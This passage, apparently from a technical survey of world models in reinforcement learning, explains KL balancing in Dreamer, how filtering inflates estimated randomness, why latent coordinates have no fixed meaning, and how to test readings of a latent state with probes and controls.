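KL balancing addresses a different problem. The prior is poor early in training, and pulling the posterior towards it would remove useful information. Hafner and colleagues therefore weighted the KL loss four times as heavily for the prior as for the posterior in DreamerV2, and ten times as heavily in DreamerV3. Above the threshold, an extra nat of divergence in DreamerV3 adds only 0.1 to the encoder's loss, so it reduces that loss overall if it improves the predictions by more than 0.1 nats.

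KL balancing raised DreamerV2's score on 44 of 55 Atari games and lowered it on 6. When researchers removed DreamerV3's robustness techniques one at a time, they found that KL balancing and free bits together contributed more than any other technique they tested. These experiments measured scores, not the information in $z$, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

Categorical variables make it easier for the prior to represent distinct possibilities. Suppose an enemy in a game is about to go left or right with equal probability, and a Gaussian posterior encodes the outcome as a narrow peak at −1 or +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best Gaussian prior is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, so it puts much of its probability on values that match neither outcome. The divergence between posterior and prior is then 2.3 nats, although the image adds only $\ln2\approx0.69$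 nats of information. A categorical prior can put half its probability on each outcome, which reduces the divergence to exactly $\ln2$ nats.

In DreamerV2, categorical variables did better than Gaussian ones on 42 of 55 games and worse on 8. Hafner and colleagues said they did not know why. Their hypotheses included a better fit to mixtures, easier optimization, and the sparsity of the code, in which only 32 of 1,024 entries are active at a time.

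### What the prediction targets add

The KL term penalizes new information, but the prediction targets determine which information reduces the prediction loss enough to outweigh that penalty. If DreamerV2 pixel values span a range of 1, leaving out a one-pixel ball adds at most 0.5 nats to the image loss. A brightness error of 0.02 across the entire 64×64 image adds about 0.8 nats. Hafner and colleagues suspected that this kind of imbalance explains DreamerV2's weak results on Video Pinball, where the ball occupies a single pixel.

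One response is to replace DreamerV3's image reconstruction loss with a loss for predicting a continuous summary of each image, as Hauri and Zenke (2026) do in *Dreamer-CDP*. A feature extractor turns the image $x_t$ into a vector $u_t$, and a predictor estimates that vector from $h_t$ alone. The new loss decreases as the angle between the two vectors shrinks, and it treats $u_t$ as a fixed target. The encoder still computes the posterior from $h_t$ and $u_t$, and the KL losses remain.

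A reconstruction loss trains $z_t$ to encode details of the current image, even if they never matter again. In Dreamer-CDP, the new loss can affect $z_t$ only through later recurrent states, so it favours details that help predict future summaries. The reward and continuation losses still apply to the current step.

Hauri and Zenke tested the model in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They used a score that gives extra weight to achievements an agent rarely unlocks.

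| Model | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP without reward gradients | 12.7% |
| Dreamer-CDP without the KL losses | 6.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP without the new prediction loss | 3.2% |

The difference in Crafter score between Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 is within the variation between runs, though Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward (9.8 compared with 11.7). So reconstruction isn't necessary for a good Crafter score, but the KL losses and reward prediction cannot replace it by themselves, since a constant $z$ would satisfy the KL losses perfectly. Substitutes for reconstruction also vary in how well they work. *MuDreamer* (2024), which also learns without reconstruction, scored 7.3% in the same comparison. Hauri and Zenke attribute this to its reliance on predicting actions, which provide a weak signal in Crafter.

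The experiment did not measure what $z$ contained, so it does not show how far the latents of the two models differ.

### Gaps between the learned posterior and the exact one

A trained decoder and prior imply an exact posterior over $z$ by Bayes' rule. The encoder only approximates this posterior, which is distinct from the belief.

Part of the error comes from limits on the distributions the encoder can output. Dreamer's encoder treats the variables in $z$ as independent given $h$ and the image. Suppose a blurry image shows either a red key on the left or a blue key on the right, and one variable encodes colour and another side. The exact posterior would give each combination half the probability. An encoder with independent variables has to either put all its probability on one combination, which makes it overconfident, or give some to a combination the image rules out, such as a blue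 key on the left.

A second source of error is that one encoder serves every input. Fitting a separate distribution to each image would be more accurate but much slower, so the network learns a general rule that may work badly for unusual images. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) distinguishes collapse of the encoder's posterior from collapse of the model's exact posterior, which need not happen at the same time. The encoder's output can therefore carry no information about an image even when the exact posterior does.

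The encoder also estimates each latent from past and current observations only, which is called filtering. The exact posterior for a recorded sequence would use smoothing, which also uses later observations to revise earlier estimates. An agent can't see future images while it acts, but they are available during training, which uses recorded sequences.

### How filtering can inflate estimated randomness

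*On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) studies how this restriction affects the learned dynamics. In its example, someone tells you that a box contains a hamster, and then a cat jumps out. You would normally conclude that the person was wrong, but if you could not revise your earlier belief, you would have to conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats.

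An RSSM has a similar problem. The KL term at time $t$ compares the posterior with a prior that starts from an earlier sample $z_{t-1}$. The model drew that sample without using $x_t$, and keeps it even if $x_t$ makes it implausible. The prior therefore has to give some probability to a jump from the mistaken old latent to the corrected new one, so the model overestimates aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness in the environment itself.

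Becker and Neumann tested this in a system simple enough to have a known answer. Its four-dimensional state followed a damped oscillation, with a transition variance of 0.01 and an observation variance of 0.025. They generated 1,000 sequences of 50 steps and trained models to learn the transition matrix and the transition variance, with everything else fixed at its true value.

Models trained with a smoothing objective recovered the true variance, while those trained with the RSSM's filtering objective learned a much larger variance and a transition matrix about ten times further from the true one. The filtering-trained models also estimated the state less accurately than an exact filter, which had no access to future observations either. Smoothing gave similar results whether the researchers computed it exactly or with a neural network, so the difference came from the objective, not from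 the use of a network.

The test left out actions and the deterministic recurrent state, so it shows that the filtering objective can inflate estimated randomness, but not how much it does so in a full RSSM. A recurrent state that retains several possibilities might reduce this inflation, because the model would not have to rely on a single earlier explanation.

### Why the inflated estimate may help control

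RSSMs control simulated robots well despite this bias, and Becker and Neumann argue that the bias helps. A world model learns to predict observations, but researchers judge the agent by its reward. As the policy improves, it reaches states that were rare in the model's training data. A model that overestimates randomness is less likely to make confident wrong predictions there. Other methods get similar protection by estimating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or imperfect learning.

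To test this, the researchers added a recurrent network that ran backwards over each recorded sequence and gave the encoder information about later images. The resulting agents did worse than those using the original RSSM, both with PlaNet's planner on six tasks and with Dreamer's policy on eight. They then added Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates epistemic uncertainty from how much predictions vary when parts of a network are randomly switched off, but this did not restore performance.

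These results are consistent with the argument but do not establish it. Becker and Neumann suspected that the backward network was a poor design. An encoder trained with information about the future also lacks that information when the agent acts, which could lower performance regardless of how much randomness the model predicts.

Their alternative, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN), avoids the backward network. Its encoder turns each image into a point in latent space and an estimate of how noisy that point is. The latent dynamics are approximately linear with Gaussian noise, so the model can filter and smooth using Kalman equations, without extra learned parameters. It has no separate deterministic memory and uses dropout to represent epistemic uncertainty in the dynamics.

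On standard control tasks, which are almost deterministic, the VRKN matched the RSSM. Without dropout, the VRKN did worse, especially with Dreamer's policy. This better supports the idea that an accurate estimate of environmental randomness has to come with some other protection against overconfidence.

The researchers then made four tasks harder by adding noise to the actions and limiting what the agent could see. In one version, discs or moving walls covered parts of the image. In another, the agent received only one image every four to eight steps. In a third, it also received readings from the robot's own body at every step. The VRKN agents collected more reward in all three settings.

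When images were missing, the VRKN could spread an accumulated error over all the steps since the last image, whereas the RSSM had to assign it to the latest transition. In a task where the agent must catch a ball in a cup, the RSSM's reconstructions did not show the ball's position, even though the ball was partly visible in most images. The VRKN's reconstructions were much better, though its reward was only slightly higher.

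Since the VRKN changed the architecture as well as the inference method, its advantage can't all be due to better uncertainty estimates. The comparison also used the Gaussian latents of PlaNet and the first Dreamer. DreamerV3 still filters, so it could have the same bias, but its categorical latents and different KL losses may change how large the effect is.

### What the entropy of z can show about confidence

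The stochastic latent $z$ is a single sample, so it doesn't measure uncertainty, although papers often describe it that way. *ELVIS* (2026), for example, describes $z$ as capturing aleatoric uncertainty. Entropy is a property of the distribution $z$ is sampled from, and it differs between the prior and the posterior. The prior's entropy measures how widely the model spreads its prediction before it receives the image. The posterior's entropy measures how much uncertainty about the latent value remains afterwards.

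Low posterior entropy does not imply confidence about the environment. In the example with two boxes and hints that are correct 80% of the time, the encoder may be almost certain that the first hint pointed left, so the posterior has very low entropy. But the object is still in the right-hand box with probability 0.2. At the next step, $h$ can carry that uncertainty, as log-odds or in some other form, without it ever appearing in the entropy of $z$.

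High entropy can be equally misleading. If two latent values lead to the same image and the same future, an even split between them adds 0.69 nats of entropy but reflects no uncertainty about the environment. DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable to keep the KL losses stable. In a model with 32 variables of 64 classes each, this keeps the posterior's entropy from falling below about 3.1 nats. Even at that minimum, more than a quarter of samples differ from the most likely value in at least one variable.

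The posterior's entropy also does not reliably show when an image is unlike any in the training data. The encoder can output a sharp posterior for such an image because the training objective does not require high entropy there. Researchers who want to estimate epistemic uncertainty usually need another measure, such as the disagreement among several separately trained models.

The prior's entropy is a more useful measure of confidence, as long as it is compared only within one trained model. If it rises each time a die is about to roll and falls when the outcome is predictable, it tracks how uncertain the model's forecast is. Researchers can separately check whether the level is right by testing whether latent values with a predicted probability of 70% occur about 70% of the time. This check is worth making because Becker and Neumann found that the filtering objective can leave the forecast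 too uncertain even after plenty of training.

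## Why single latent coordinates have no fixed meaning

Suppose unit 17 of the recurrent state $h$ rises whenever the cart moves right, and a researcher labels it "cart position". The label may fit that network, but the training objective gives no reason to expect it to. The objective depends only on the model's predictions, and another network could make the same predictions with the position spread over many units.

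### Recoding the latent state

Take a trained RSSM and choose two smooth invertible maps, $S$ for the recurrent state and $T$ for the stochastic latent. Then build a second model with $h'=S(h)$ and $z'=T(z)$. Its networks undo the maps on their inputs, and any network that outputs part of the latent state applies them again:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f'(h',z',a)&=S\big(f(S^{-1}(h'),T^{-1}(z'),a)\big)\\
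p'(x\mid h',z')&=p\big(x\mid S^{-1}(h'),T^{-1}(z')\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The reward predictor, continuation predictor, policy and critic undo the maps as the decoder does. To sample $z'$, the new prior and posterior sample $z$ as before and then apply $T$. The second model therefore assigns the same probabilities to images, rewards and actions as the first model does.

The KL divergence stays the same too. Where $T$ stretches the space around $z$, it divides the posterior density and the prior density by the same factor, $|\det J_T(z)|$, where $J_T$ is the matrix of $T$'s derivatives. The factor cancels:

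$$\ln\frac{q'(z'\mid h',x)}{p'(z'\mid h')}=\ln\frac{q(z\mid h,x)\,/\,|\det J_T(z)|}{p(z\mid h)\,/\,|\det J_T(z)|}=\ln\frac{q(z\mid h,x)}{p(z\mid h)}.$$

For categorical latents, $T$ renames the values, and each value keeps its probability. Every term of the objective is the same for both models, so no amount of data would favour one over the other.

The same problem affects latent-variable models in general. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) consider models with continuous latents and decoders that never map two latents to the same output. If two such models generate the same data distribution, their decoders differ only by a change of latent coordinates. Identifiability is the degree to which the data and the objective rule out such changes. In a very simple model with a linear decoder and Gaussian latents, the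 only changes still possible are rotations, but a flexible decoder allows almost any smooth invertible map.

### Position and velocity in mixed coordinates

Suppose a cart's latent state consists of its position $p$ in metres and its velocity $v$ in metres per second. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the action $a$ is an acceleration:

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+0.1\,v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+0.1\,a_t.$$

A second model stores the sum $u=p+v$ and the difference $w=p-v$. Its dynamics are

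$$u_{t+1}=1.05\,u_t-0.05\,w_t+0.1\,a_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=0.05\,u_t+0.95\,w_t-0.1\,a_t,$$

and its decoder draws the cart at $(u+w)/2$. If the cart is at 2 metres, moving at 1 metre per second with no acceleration, the first model goes from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1). The second goes from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1.1) and also draws the cart at 2.1 metres.

Neither $u$ nor $w$ is a familiar physical quantity. But if position varies much more than velocity in the data, both correlate strongly with position, and a researcher could easily mislabel each as position. Changing only one of them would reveal the mistake, because adding 1 to $u$ moves the cart by half a metre and also increases its velocity by half a metre per second. To move the cart one metre without changing its velocity, the researcher has to add 1 to both $u$ and $w$.

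A linear probe can miss a quantity that the latent state encodes non-linearly, as with the log-odds in the two-box example. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated cart and pole. After they passed the true state through an invertible non-linear map, a linear probe recovered the state poorly, but a non-linear probe recovered it perfectly.

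### Which changes are exact for a real network

The argument so far assumes that the networks around the latent state can compute any function. A real RSSM has fixed layers and a fixed type of output distribution, so fewer of these changes are exact.

With categorical latents, we can reorder the variables and relabel the classes within each one to get an equivalent model. DreamerV2 has 32 variables with 32 classes each, which gives more than $10^{1168}$ equivalent versions. Recoding several variables jointly usually fails, because the encoder treats them as independent. Suppose $A$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $B$ is independently 1 with probability 0.9. If we replace $B$ with a variable that is 1 when $A$ and $B$ differ and 0 otherwise, the new variable is 1 with probability 0.9 when $A=0$ but 0.1 when $A=1$, so an encoder with independent outputs cannot represent it together with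 $A$.

With diagonal Gaussians, we can reorder the variables and rescale each one, as long as the network can rescale its standard deviations to match. A network that outputs the logarithm of the standard deviation can do this by adding a constant. Mixing variables usually fails because it makes their errors correlated, which a diagonal Gaussian cannot represent. For example, if the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the cart's position and 1 for its velocity, then $u$ and $w$ have a correlation of about −0.98. The architecture therefore favours axes along which the posterior's errors are independent, but these need not be position and velocity.

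For the recurrent state, the changes that preserve the model's behavior exactly are reordering and sign flips. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) points out that reordering a recurrent network's units requires the same reordering of the rows and columns of its recurrent weights. In a gated network, every gate's weights and biases must be reordered too, as *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) describes for a related design, the LSTM. Sign flips work in a plain gated recurrent unit because $\tanh(-y)=-\tanh(y)$. To flip unit 17, we negate the weights and bias that produce its candidate value, and all the weights that read the unit. The gates keep their values, and the new state changes sign because it is a mixture of an old value and a candidate that have both changed sign.

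Doubling a unit's value is not an exact symmetry, because tanh never exceeds 1. Rotations generally aren't symmetries either, as Dräger (2026) notes for plain tanh networks in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*. Layer normalization would also break the sign-flip symmetry, because it subtracts the average over units, and flipping one unit changes that average.

Separately trained RSSMs can differ by more than these exact changes, so matching up their units is not always enough. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) tested how similar separate runs are by encoding the same observations with two runs of a model and fitting the best linear map, plus a constant, from one set of latents to the other. For DreamerV3, the map explained only 43.4% of the variance, averaged over three control tasks. It would have explained 100% if the runs had differed only by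 the exact changes, since each of those is linear apart from a constant. Some of the gap may come from differences in what the runs encoded, because each DreamerV3 agent collects its own training data.

Networks can also differ internally in ways that barely affect task performance. In a 72-unit network that had to repeat a stored sequence, Dräger deleted one block of recurrent connections and accuracy stayed at 100%. Deleting another block reduced it to 64%. The blocks that mattered varied between tasks and between trained networks. Dräger did not test gated networks, so these results are only a reason to suspect that RSSMs can also differ internally with little effect on performance.

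### What recent theorems guarantee

With stronger assumptions, it is possible to prove that training recovers the true state up to a much smaller family of maps. In July 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, proved such a result for a model that predicts the encoding of the next observation instead of reconstructing images. They assume that the true state $s$ follows linear dynamics,

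$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+\xi_t,$$

with Gaussian noise $\xi_t$, that states and actions are jointly Gaussian, and that each observation determines the state. The encoder's output must follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which stops it from giving every observation the same code.

The theorem also requires the state to be predictable enough in every direction. Let $R$ be the covariance of $As_t+Ba_t$, the predictable part of the next state. Its smallest eigenvalue must exceed the square of its largest. Otherwise the encoder might do better by encoding both a variable and its square, leaving out a different variable. If 90% of one variable's variance is predictable, then 81% of the variance of its square is also predictable. The encoder could drop a second variable that is only 50% predictable in favor of that square, but it would keep one that is 85% predictable.

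Actions must also vary for a given state. If the policy always chose $a=Ks$, the data would determine only $A+BK$, and the model could not separate the effect of the action from what would have happened without it. A little variation is enough for the theorem but leaves the estimate unreliable. With an exploration noise variance of 0.01, a model's prediction error can be 100 times larger on a wider range of actions than on the policy's own.

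Under these conditions, every optimal encoder outputs $Qs$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and the predictor outputs $Q(As+Ba)$. $Q$ preserves distances and angles between states, but it can mix all the true variables, so a single coordinate such as unit 17 has no fixed meaning.

Rotating a standard Gaussian doesn't change it, so the distribution of the latents cannot reveal the rotation. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (October 2026) instead used how each observed variable depends on each latent. They call the set of observed variables that a latent affects its footprint. Suppose an object's position affects one set of measurements and its colour affects another. If a rotation mixes the two latents, each new latent affects both sets. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation that gives the latents the smallest total footprint.

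Zheng and colleagues prove that this method recovers the latents up to order and sign if the representation is already correct up to a rotation, no two latents have the same footprint, and the effects of different latents do not cancel out. In tests where two latents had identical footprints, the method found only the plane they span. It recovered the latents almost perfectly when their footprints differed, even by one observed variable. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

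RSSMs do not meet several of the assumptions behind these theorems.

| Assumption | Does an RSSM meet it? |
|---|---|
| One observation determines the state | Usually not, since a single image does not show velocity |
| Linear dynamics with Gaussian noise | Not in most control tasks |
| Latents follow a standard Gaussian | No, the prior is learned, and later versions use categorical latents |
| Actions vary for a given state | Often, because the policy samples its actions, but less as it becomes more certain |
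| Latents have distinct footprints | Depends on the environment |

DSReg can be applied after training, so one could try it on an RSSM anyway. But if the latents of two DreamerV3 runs were both rotations of the same true state, a linear map would align them almost perfectly, and Schmidt and colleagues found that it did not.

In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) add a small network to a frozen diffusion model and train it with extra information such as time or control inputs. If that information changes the latents' distribution in enough different ways, their theorem guarantees recovery of each true variable up to order and an invertible transformation of its scale. The theorem does not cover RSSMs either.

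### History bypass

A latent variable can also carry almost no information while the model performs well, if the model can get information about the past from another source. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this history bypass. A decoder that receives both a latent state and the full history of observations can ignore the latent state and predict from the history, so its predictions can be optimal even if the latent state is constant. Without the history, the decoder can predict optimally only if the latent state is a sufficient summary of the past, at least for predicting the next observation.

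Gao and colleagues tested both designs, with and without direct access to the history, using language models that predict text-based games. The latent state was a written list of facts. They scored it against the facts needed to produce the next observation using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and incorrect facts. On the more complex observations in one game, the largest model predicted about equally well with and without access to the history (0.69 and 0.71), but its written state scored 0.43 with access and 0.53 without. Access to the history made the latent state less informative, though it still held a good deal of the needed information.

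RSSMs have been described as free of history bypass, because every prediction goes through the latent state. That is true of $h$ and $z$ together, but the decoder receives both, so information can reach it through $h$ without being in $z$. The recoding argument makes this precise. The prior and posterior both depend on $h$, so the map $T$ can depend on $h$ too, without changing the KL divergence.

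Suppose $h$ predicts that the cart is at 2.0 metres, and the image shows it at 2.3. One model could store 2.3 in $z$, while another could store the prediction error, 0.3, and have its decoder add the 2.0 from $h$. The prior and posterior means differ between the two models by the same amount, so both models have the same loss. A probe on $z$ alone would find the cart's position in the first model but only the prediction error in the second. A flexible enough probe on $h$ and $z$ together would find the position in both.

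$z$ must carry some information about the images, because $h$ receives them only through $z$. This constraint is weaker in Dreamer 4. Gao and colleagues point out that the model conditions on the whole sequence of past latents, so any one of them may hold little memory.

### Good control does not require faithful dynamics

An agent that controls a cart well may not have a latent state that evolves as the real cart does. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if its latents preserve the full state and its prediction of the next latent matches the encoding of the actual next observation. To measure the second property, they run the model forward with recorded actions but no new observations, then compute how much of the variance in the latents encoded from the real observations is explained by the predicted latents. They call this measure latent rollout consistency.

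Schmidt and colleagues used the same measure to compare DreamerV3 with three models that do not reconstruct images. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards. LeWM and their own model, world2vec, learn without rewards and plan towards a goal. Training world2vec to predict many steps ahead, and having it predict the latent state's rate of change, greatly improved its rollouts. The table gives the two consistency measures, averaged over three tasks, and the reward out of 1,000 for each task.

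| Model | Rollout consistency after 1 second | Agreement between runs | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 43.4% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 87.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 99.5% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec (contrastive version) | 97.7% | 95.5% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

TD-MPC2 controlled all three systems well with very inaccurate rollouts, and DreamerV3 did so with mediocre ones. World2vec shows that accurate rollouts are not sufficient either, since it failed at CartPole. LeWM's separate runs agreed almost perfectly on how to encode an observation, so a reproducible encoding doesn't guarantee useful dynamics. (Its rollout score is partly due to test data that differed from its training data on Reacher.)

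Rollout consistency depends on the latent coordinates, so stretching a badly predicted coordinate gives it more weight and lowers the score. To address this weakness, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also decoded the predicted latents into physical quantities and compared those with the true state. This second measure correlated strongly with rollout consistency (0.81), and high reward still occurred alongside inaccurate rollouts. The result also held when each agent chose its own actions instead of following random ones.

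TD-MPC2 can succeed with a poor dynamics model, seemingly because its reward, value and policy networks compensate. Planning without these networks, using the latent dynamics alone, sharply reduced reward on Pendulum and CartPole from images. The researchers did not repeat this test on DreamerV3, and the tasks were simple and deterministic. The results are therefore counterexamples to the idea that good control implies faithful dynamics, but they don't show that every world model has unfaithful dynamics.

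### What survives a change of coordinates

An exact recoding of the latent state changes neither the model's input-output behaviour nor the information that a sufficiently flexible probe can extract. But a linear probe's score is only guaranteed to stay the same if the recoding is linear. A single unit, such as unit 17, keeps its meaning only if the recoding leaves that unit in place, so a label found in one training run should be tested again before it is applied to another.

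Euclidean distances between latent states generally change when the latent coordinates change. Suppose one state differs from a reference state by 3 metres in position and another by 1 metre per second in velocity. In these units, the second state is closer to the reference. If the model stores velocity in centimetres per second instead, the second state is 100 units away and the first is closer. The Reward Observability Fraction, a score proposed for a lunar-lander world model, depends on scaling in a similar way. Syrota and colleagues saw this effect when they retrained a model of gene activity. Each run produced similar clusters of cells, but the distances between cell types changed substantially.

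One solution is to decode each path between two latent states, measure its length in the space of observations, and take the shortest length as the distance between the states. This distance does not depend on the latent coordinates, but it requires continuous latents and a decoder that never maps two latent states to the same output. An RSSM's image decoder fails the second requirement when two states differ only in velocity. They decode to the same image, so the distance between them could be zero.

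A subspace keeps its meaning under a change of coordinates if it is transformed with them. In the original cart model, changing position alone means moving along the $p$ axis, while in the mixed model it means moving along the diagonal on which $u$ and $w$ change equally. But a probe's weights do not always point along the direction that changes only the quantity it measures. If a model stores $p+v$ and $v$, a probe recovers position by subtracting the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Moving the latent state by (1, −1) would shift the cart by 2 metres and also reduce its velocity by 1 metre per second. Shifting the cart without changing its velocity requires changing only the first coordinate.

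## Testing a reading by decoding it from the latent state

A flexible enough probe can decode a cart's position from the latent state whatever coordinates the model uses, so decoding is usually the first test of a reading. But a reading can easily pass this test for the wrong reason. The probe might memorize its training examples, or the position might be just as easy to decode from the current image. Most of the effort goes into ruling out such explanations.

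### Recording whole episodes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a trained RSSM's latent state encodes how far a robot has walked. The researcher freezes the model, runs it through complete recorded episodes using the robot's recorded actions, and stores $h_t$, $z_t$ and the true distance from the simulator at every step. Each run starts at the beginning of an episode because $h_t$ depends on the earlier steps. If the model started halfway through with $h$ at zero, $h$ would contain no record of the distance already covered.

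The researcher then trains separate probes to predict the distance from $h_t$ alone, $z_t$ alone, and both together. The joint probe is necessary because a quantity can be split between the two, as when $h_t$ holds a prediction and $z_t$ holds only the error. The probe on $h_t$ tests what the model had remembered or predicted before the current image arrived. For $z_t$, the researcher can record either the sample or the posterior's probabilities. The probabilities are less noisy, but the policy and decoder receive only the sample.

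The researcher should hold out whole episodes for testing, because consecutive latent states are often nearly identical. If a random 20% of steps were held out instead, about 96% of them would have at least one neighbouring step in the training set, so a probe could do well by matching each test state to a similar training state. The problem is worse for a label that stays the same all episode, such as the layout of a maze, because the probe only has to identify the episode.

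Pasukonis and colleagues avoided this problem in the Memory Maze by using 29,000 episodes for training and 1,000 others for testing, with a random maze in each. They also plotted the probe's error over an episode. It started high and fell as the agent explored, which we would expect if the latent state was accumulating information about the maze.

### Linear and non-linear probes

If $v_t$ is the recorded vector and $y_t$ the true value, a linear probe predicts $\hat y_t=w\cdot v_t+b$. Ridge regression, a common way to fit one, chooses the weights that minimize

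$$\sum_t(y_t-\hat y_t)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The second term penalizes large weights, which reduces overfitting. The usual score on the test data is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t(y_t-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than this guess gets a negative score. If a ball's position has a standard deviation of 20 pixels, an $R^2$ of 0.85 still leaves a typical error of about 8 pixels.

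A non-linear probe is usually a small neural network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a long disagreement among language researchers about how complex a probe should be. Some prefer simple probes because a complex one may infer features that the original model never uses. Others argue for the most complex probe available because it best estimates how much information is present.

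Finding that a world model's latent state contains some piece of information is often not very interesting. The state is computed from images and actions, so it can't contain more information about the environment than they do. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the related point that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input. A world model can, however, retain information after it leaves view and put it in a form that is easy to decode. A linear probe tests for one such form, but its failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing.

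It therefore helps to try probes of several sizes. Adding layers to the four-layer probe in the Memory Maze made little difference to the score, which suggests that the probe's capacity was no longer limiting it.

### What the controls rule out

A decoding score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The table lists three controls and, for each, what it would mean if it scored as well as the trained latent state.

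| Control | What an equally good score would mean |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels of the current image | The label is already easy to decode from the image, so the score is no evidence of memory or useful processing |
| Untrained model with the same architecture | A random network preserves enough information, so the score is no evidence of learning |
| Shuffled labels | The probe is memorizing, or information has leaked from the training data into the test |

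The pixel control can be too easy to beat because a linear probe may fail on raw pixels even when the object is plainly visible. A fairer comparison also trains a non-linear probe on the image. Pasukonis and colleagues used a trained image encoder without memory, which tests more directly whether a score depends on earlier images.

The comparison with an untrained model matters because probes can decode significant information from random features. Belinkov cites several studies that found this, although a probe could decode very little from the untrained RSSM in the Memory Maze.

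Using shuffled labels as a control takes more care. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could solve the control task only by memorizing the labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as neural networks but more selective. A probe on one layer of the language model ELMo was only about as accurate as one on a random representation, but much more selective. Comparing with an untrained model can therefore lead to a different conclusion than comparing with shuffled labels.

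Shuffling an RSSM's labels independently at every step leaves no pattern that carries over to the test set, so even a probe that memorizes will fail. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would give each episode the maze layout of another episode. A probe could score well on these wrong layouts only if the data were split by step, because it could then memorize an episode's layout from training steps and repeat it on test steps from the same episode. A high score would therefore expose the leak between the training and test sets.

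None of these controls shows that the world model uses the quantity. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained language models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models.

### Ball positions in two Atari world models

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) used this approach on IRIS and DIAMOND, neither of which is an RSSM. In IRIS, a tokenizer compresses each frame into 16 tokens, and a transformer predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which generates the next frame by removing noise. Its network compresses the image through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, before expanding it again.

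Zhang recorded 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong, took the true positions from the games' memory, and fitted probes to every layer. The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes in Breakout at each model's best layer.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
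| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

In Pong, the ball's position was easier to decode, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Zhang suggests this is because Pong has no bricks and fewer objects.

The paddle result is weak evidence about either model because a linear probe does just as well on raw pixels. The ball result is more informative because all three controls fail, but their scores are far below zero, which is a sign of overfitting. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values, and each probe trained on only 8,000 frames. A better pixel probe could probably find the ball, since it is usually visible. Zhang does not say whether the cross-validation kept episodes apart, so similar frames may have appeared in both training and test data.

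The IRIS tokenizer encodes each frame without history, and a probe on its output already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The transformer raised this only to 0.85. Nearly all of the result therefore reflects how IRIS encodes a frame rather than how it predicts the next one. Zhang interprets this as a division of labour in which the transformer handles change over time, but acknowledges that probes on single frames may miss that change. A probe for the ball's velocity, which no single frame shows, would be a better test.

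DIAMOND shows why both linear and non-linear probes are needed. In one of its later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scored −0.27, while a non-linear probe scored 0.91. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer scored 0.95, so the form of the encoding can depend on the game even within one architecture.

Zhang also shifted the IRIS hidden states along the directions the probes had found, to test whether the model uses them.

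### Position in Crafter

Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa probed an actual RSSM in a small study, *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*. They trained DreamerV3 on Crafter, collected 9,712 latent states at each of two points in training, and tried to decode the player's coordinates from $h$ and $z$ separately. The table shows the average $R^2$ for the two coordinates.

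| Input | Linear, earlier | Linear, later | Non-linear, earlier | Non-linear, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state $h$ | −0.0004 | −0.003 | −0.001 | −0.005 |
| Stochastic latent $z$ | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

This seems to contradict the usual account of $h$ as the model's memory, but the way the images were passed in may explain it. A player's position on a map can be worked out from its past moves, so we would expect $h$ to be the better source. Nonaka and colleagues, however, describe passing "randomly sampled image vectors" through the model. If each image was passed in without its history, the model would have computed the same $h$ from the same blank starting state every time, and no probe on $h$ could have done better than a constant guess.

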